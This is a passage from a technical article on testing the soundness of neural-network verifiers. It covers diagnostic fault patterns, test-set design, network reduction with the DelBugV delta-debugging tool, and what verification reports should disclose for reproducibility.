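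A verifier that checks only the last alternative gives the same pattern as one that treats "or" as "and". Writing "and" in the query file by mistake also gives this pattern, but check 1 finds that mistake because the output assertions for D are false at the centre. With either verifier fault, the file is correct and check 1 reports a false pass. Reversing the order of the classes distinguishes the two verifier faults. The last rival in case D is then class 0, which beats class 2, so a verifier that checks only the last alternative now fails D and gets all four cases right. A verifier that treats "or" as "and" still passes D, because order doesn't affect "and".

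The last-alternative fault is also a reason to run check 5. The other five faults change the query before it reaches the verifier's attack, so the pattern is the same whether the attack is on or off. But if only the proof engine ignores the earlier alternatives, an attack that reads the query correctly will find the counterexample to D, and all four verdicts will look right.

### What the pattern requires of a test set

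Misclassified inputs can't reveal a shrunken radius. C and D fail at the centre of the box, so the verifier still gives the correct verdict on them when the box is 255 times too narrow. Only B exposes the fault, because it fails away from the centre.

Testing with one wrong label can also miss a fault that another wrong label would reveal. C misses both faults that affect the alternatives, because class 1 is last at the centre and loses to every rival. D catches them because class 2 is in the middle. C catches reversed inequalities, but D doesn't. On a network with ten classes, a tester can take one correctly classified input and require each of the nine wrong classes in turn. All nine properties are false at the centre, but with "and" in place of "or" and a very small radius, eight of them pass. Only the property for the lowest-scoring class still fails, so testing that class alone would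 miss the fault.

A test set also needs properties that hold. A verifier that always answers sat would get B, C and D right, and only A would expose it. In the tests by Manino and colleagues, some software verifiers reported bugs that didn't exist, and a test set with only failing properties would have missed those errors. Kaulen and colleagues announced that every instance in the 2025 competition version of SoundnessBench was sat, so that version contained no properties that hold.

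Cases A, B and D are enough to detect all six faults, but not to tell them apart. Without C, taking the label from the prediction would give the same results (pass, fail, pass) as writing "and" instead of "or".

The table covers one fault at a time, but two faults can make all four cases pass even when neither would alone. If a script takes the label from the prediction and also divides the radius by 255, C and D turn into A, and B's radius becomes small enough for the property to hold. The results then look like those from an empty box. Check 3 can distinguish the two causes, because here the box still contains points and the query without its output condition should return sat. The tester should run all four cases again after each repair, in case another fault remains.

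### Reducing a failing case

When a verifier passes a known-false instance, its developers need an example small enough to follow by hand, because the error is hard to trace in a network with thousands of neurons. Programmers often find such examples by delta debugging, in which they repeatedly simplify the input that triggers a bug and keep each change only if the bug still occurs. According to *WDD* (2024), the first delta debugging algorithm, ddmin, treats the input as a list and removes parts of it in the style of a binary search.

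Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem applied the idea to neural-network verifiers in *DelBugV*. Their tool simplifies the network and leaves the property alone, because properties are usually simple already and the size of the network has a crucial effect on running time. It has three ways to simplify, all based on a counterexample that one of the verifiers returned:

- It replaces every ReLU in a layer with a linear function. A ReLU that is on at the counterexample becomes the identity, and one that is off becomes zero. The layer then has no non-linear part and can merge with the next one.
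- It converts a convolutional layer into an ordinary fully connected one and then does the same.
- It merges two neurons of a layer into one. If one is on at the counterexample and the other is off, it simply deletes the one that is off.

To merge two neurons that are both on, the tool averages their incoming weights and biases, so the new neuron's value at the counterexample is the average of the old values $v_b$ and $v_c$. If the old outgoing weights were $w_b$ and $w_c$, the new one is

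$$w = \frac{2\,(w_b v_b + w_c v_c)}{v_b + v_c}.$$

In the paper's example, the two neurons have values 4 and 2 and outgoing weights 0.25 and 2, so they contribute 5 to the output. The merged neuron has value 3 and weight 5/3, so it also contributes 5.

Case D shows how a reduction can point to the cause. Suppose the verifier counts only the last alternative. At the centre, the ReLU behind $y_0$ is on and the one behind $y_1$ is off, so the first method gives

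$$y_0 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_1 = 0, \qquad y_2 = 0.1.$$

The verifier still falsely passes the query, so the bug does not involve the ReLUs. A developer can then replace the whole network by hand with the constant logits (0.4, 0, 0.1). The false pass remains, leaving only two comparisons to check, the first true and the second false.

Not every simplification preserves the bug. Suppose a different verifier shrinks every radius by 60% internally and therefore passes case B. At the counterexample (0.4, 0.6), the ReLU behind $y_0$ is off, so the first method sets $y_0$ to 0 everywhere. Class 2 now scores higher than class 0 at every point, including the centre, so even the faulty verifier returns sat. The tool has to undo this step and try another.

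### Whether the reduction needs a second verifier

DelBugV runs the faulty verifier and a second one, the oracle, on each simplified network to check whether the bug is still there. It keeps the simplification if the two verifiers disagree or if the faulty one returns an invalid counterexample. A timeout or an error counts as a failed step. There is a small risk of a "flip", in which the oracle gets the answer wrong and the faulty verifier gets it right. Elsaleh and Katz suggest using several oracles that agree with each other.

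The published version of the paper adds that a faulty unsat answer always requires an oracle. That seems too strict when the tester already has a counterexample, as with any known-false instance. By the formulas above, none of the three methods changes the network's output at the counterexample, apart from rounding. The same input therefore remains a counterexample after every step, and one run of the simplified network confirms it:

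```
x = the known counterexample
for each possible simplification:
    smaller = simplify(network, x)
    if x is a counterexample for smaller
       and verifier(smaller) == unsat:
        network = smaller
```

This version needs no second verifier and rules out a flip, because any unsat answer is wrong as long as `x` is a counterexample. The loop restarts after each successful simplification and stops when none works.

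### How small the cases become

Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on 13 disagreements from VNN-COMP 2021 that involved Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl, a collection of verifiers written in Julia. In eleven of these, DelBugV reduced ACAS Xu networks from 310 neurons to between 6 and 13. It also reduced an MNIST network from 1,306 neurons to 11 and a convolutional network from 9,326 to 12. The average reduction was 96.8%.

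The neuron counts for the MNIST network are not quite consistent. The original 1,306 neurons include the network's 784 inputs. The reduced network should still have all of those inputs, because the tool doesn't change the property, so the figure of 11 apparently counts the input layer as a single neuron. Without the inputs, the network went from 522 neurons to about 10, still a 98% reduction.

The structure of the reduced networks may be more useful to a developer than their size. Six of the 13 had no hidden layers left, so those bugs occurred even on a linear function. One reduced network kept all eight of its layers, which suggests that its bug depended on the ReLUs, or at least that making any layer linear would hide the bug.

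The order of the steps mainly affects how many verifier runs are needed. When the tool merged neurons in arbitrary order, 37.2% of the attempts succeeded. When it started with neurons that are off at the counterexample and paired up neurons with similar values, 75.9% succeeded. The final networks were about equally small, but each failed attempt wastes a round of verifier runs.

DelBugV handles only piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, so it couldn't have reduced the false passes on vision transformers. A reduced case may trigger a different bug from the original, so developers should rerun the original query after a fix. Elsaleh and Katz measured how small DelBugV made the networks, but not whether anyone found the bugs faster.

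Later work has improved related techniques. *WDD* (weighted delta debugging) takes the size of elements into account, because ddmin spends much of its effort on large elements that it is unlikely to remove. This might help with networks whose layers differ greatly in size. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, which Katz co-wrote, shrinks proofs by removing facts that the verifier derived but the proof doesn't need. This adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Shrinking proofs makes correct unsat answers easier to check but doesn't help with a false pass, which has no valid proof to shrink.

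### What to report

Readers of a table of verification results can't repeat most of these checks unless they know how the table was produced. They first need the tool's version, because a bug may exist in one version and not in the next. Ladner and colleagues give the exact source-code commit for 12 of the 13 entrants in 2026. For α,β-CROWN, they link to a separate repository that its developers keep for reproducing the competition results.

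The settings matter as much as the version. NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark, and one of the available methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. The report should give the settings, the time limit and whether the preliminary attack was on for each group of queries, because a single line of settings for the whole paper would hide these differences.

The report should also state whether the properties require the true label or the predicted one, and how many centres the network misclassified. If they require the true label, no property around a misclassified centre should pass, and the number that did is worth reporting even when it is zero.

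If somebody removed inputs before the run, readers need to know how many and why. For a benchmark contributed in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for one CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 2/255. The network classifies 83.54% of the images correctly. The verifier certified 66.04%, timed out on 6.58%, and presumably refuted the remaining 27.38%, which include the 16.46% that the network misclassifies. These figures are consistent with each other, and verified accuracy stays below ordinary accuracy. The benchmark itself contains only ten properties for each network, chosen by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, so a pass rate on those ten can't be compared with the network's accuracy.

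For known-false instances, the report should state how many fail at the centre and how many fail only away from it, and give the counts of sat, unsat, unknown and timeouts for each group. Saying only that "the verifier passed our soundness tests" is too vague. The report should also give results on similar properties that hold, so that readers can see whether the tool proved anything.

Numerical precision matters for both the verifier and the deployed network. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness on CPUs, but their description doesn't extend that promise to GPUs, which the tool can also use. A pass from either tool is therefore hard to judge without knowing the number format and the type of processor. For the network, Ladner and colleagues set a good example by reporting that the counterexamples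 were checked with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and ONNX 1.21.0, under Python 3.12, on a CPU. The report should also include any lower bound the verifier computes on the margin.

Finally, the report should come with the network and query files, and the centres with their labels. Anyone can then repeat the first two checks in minutes, without installing the verifier.
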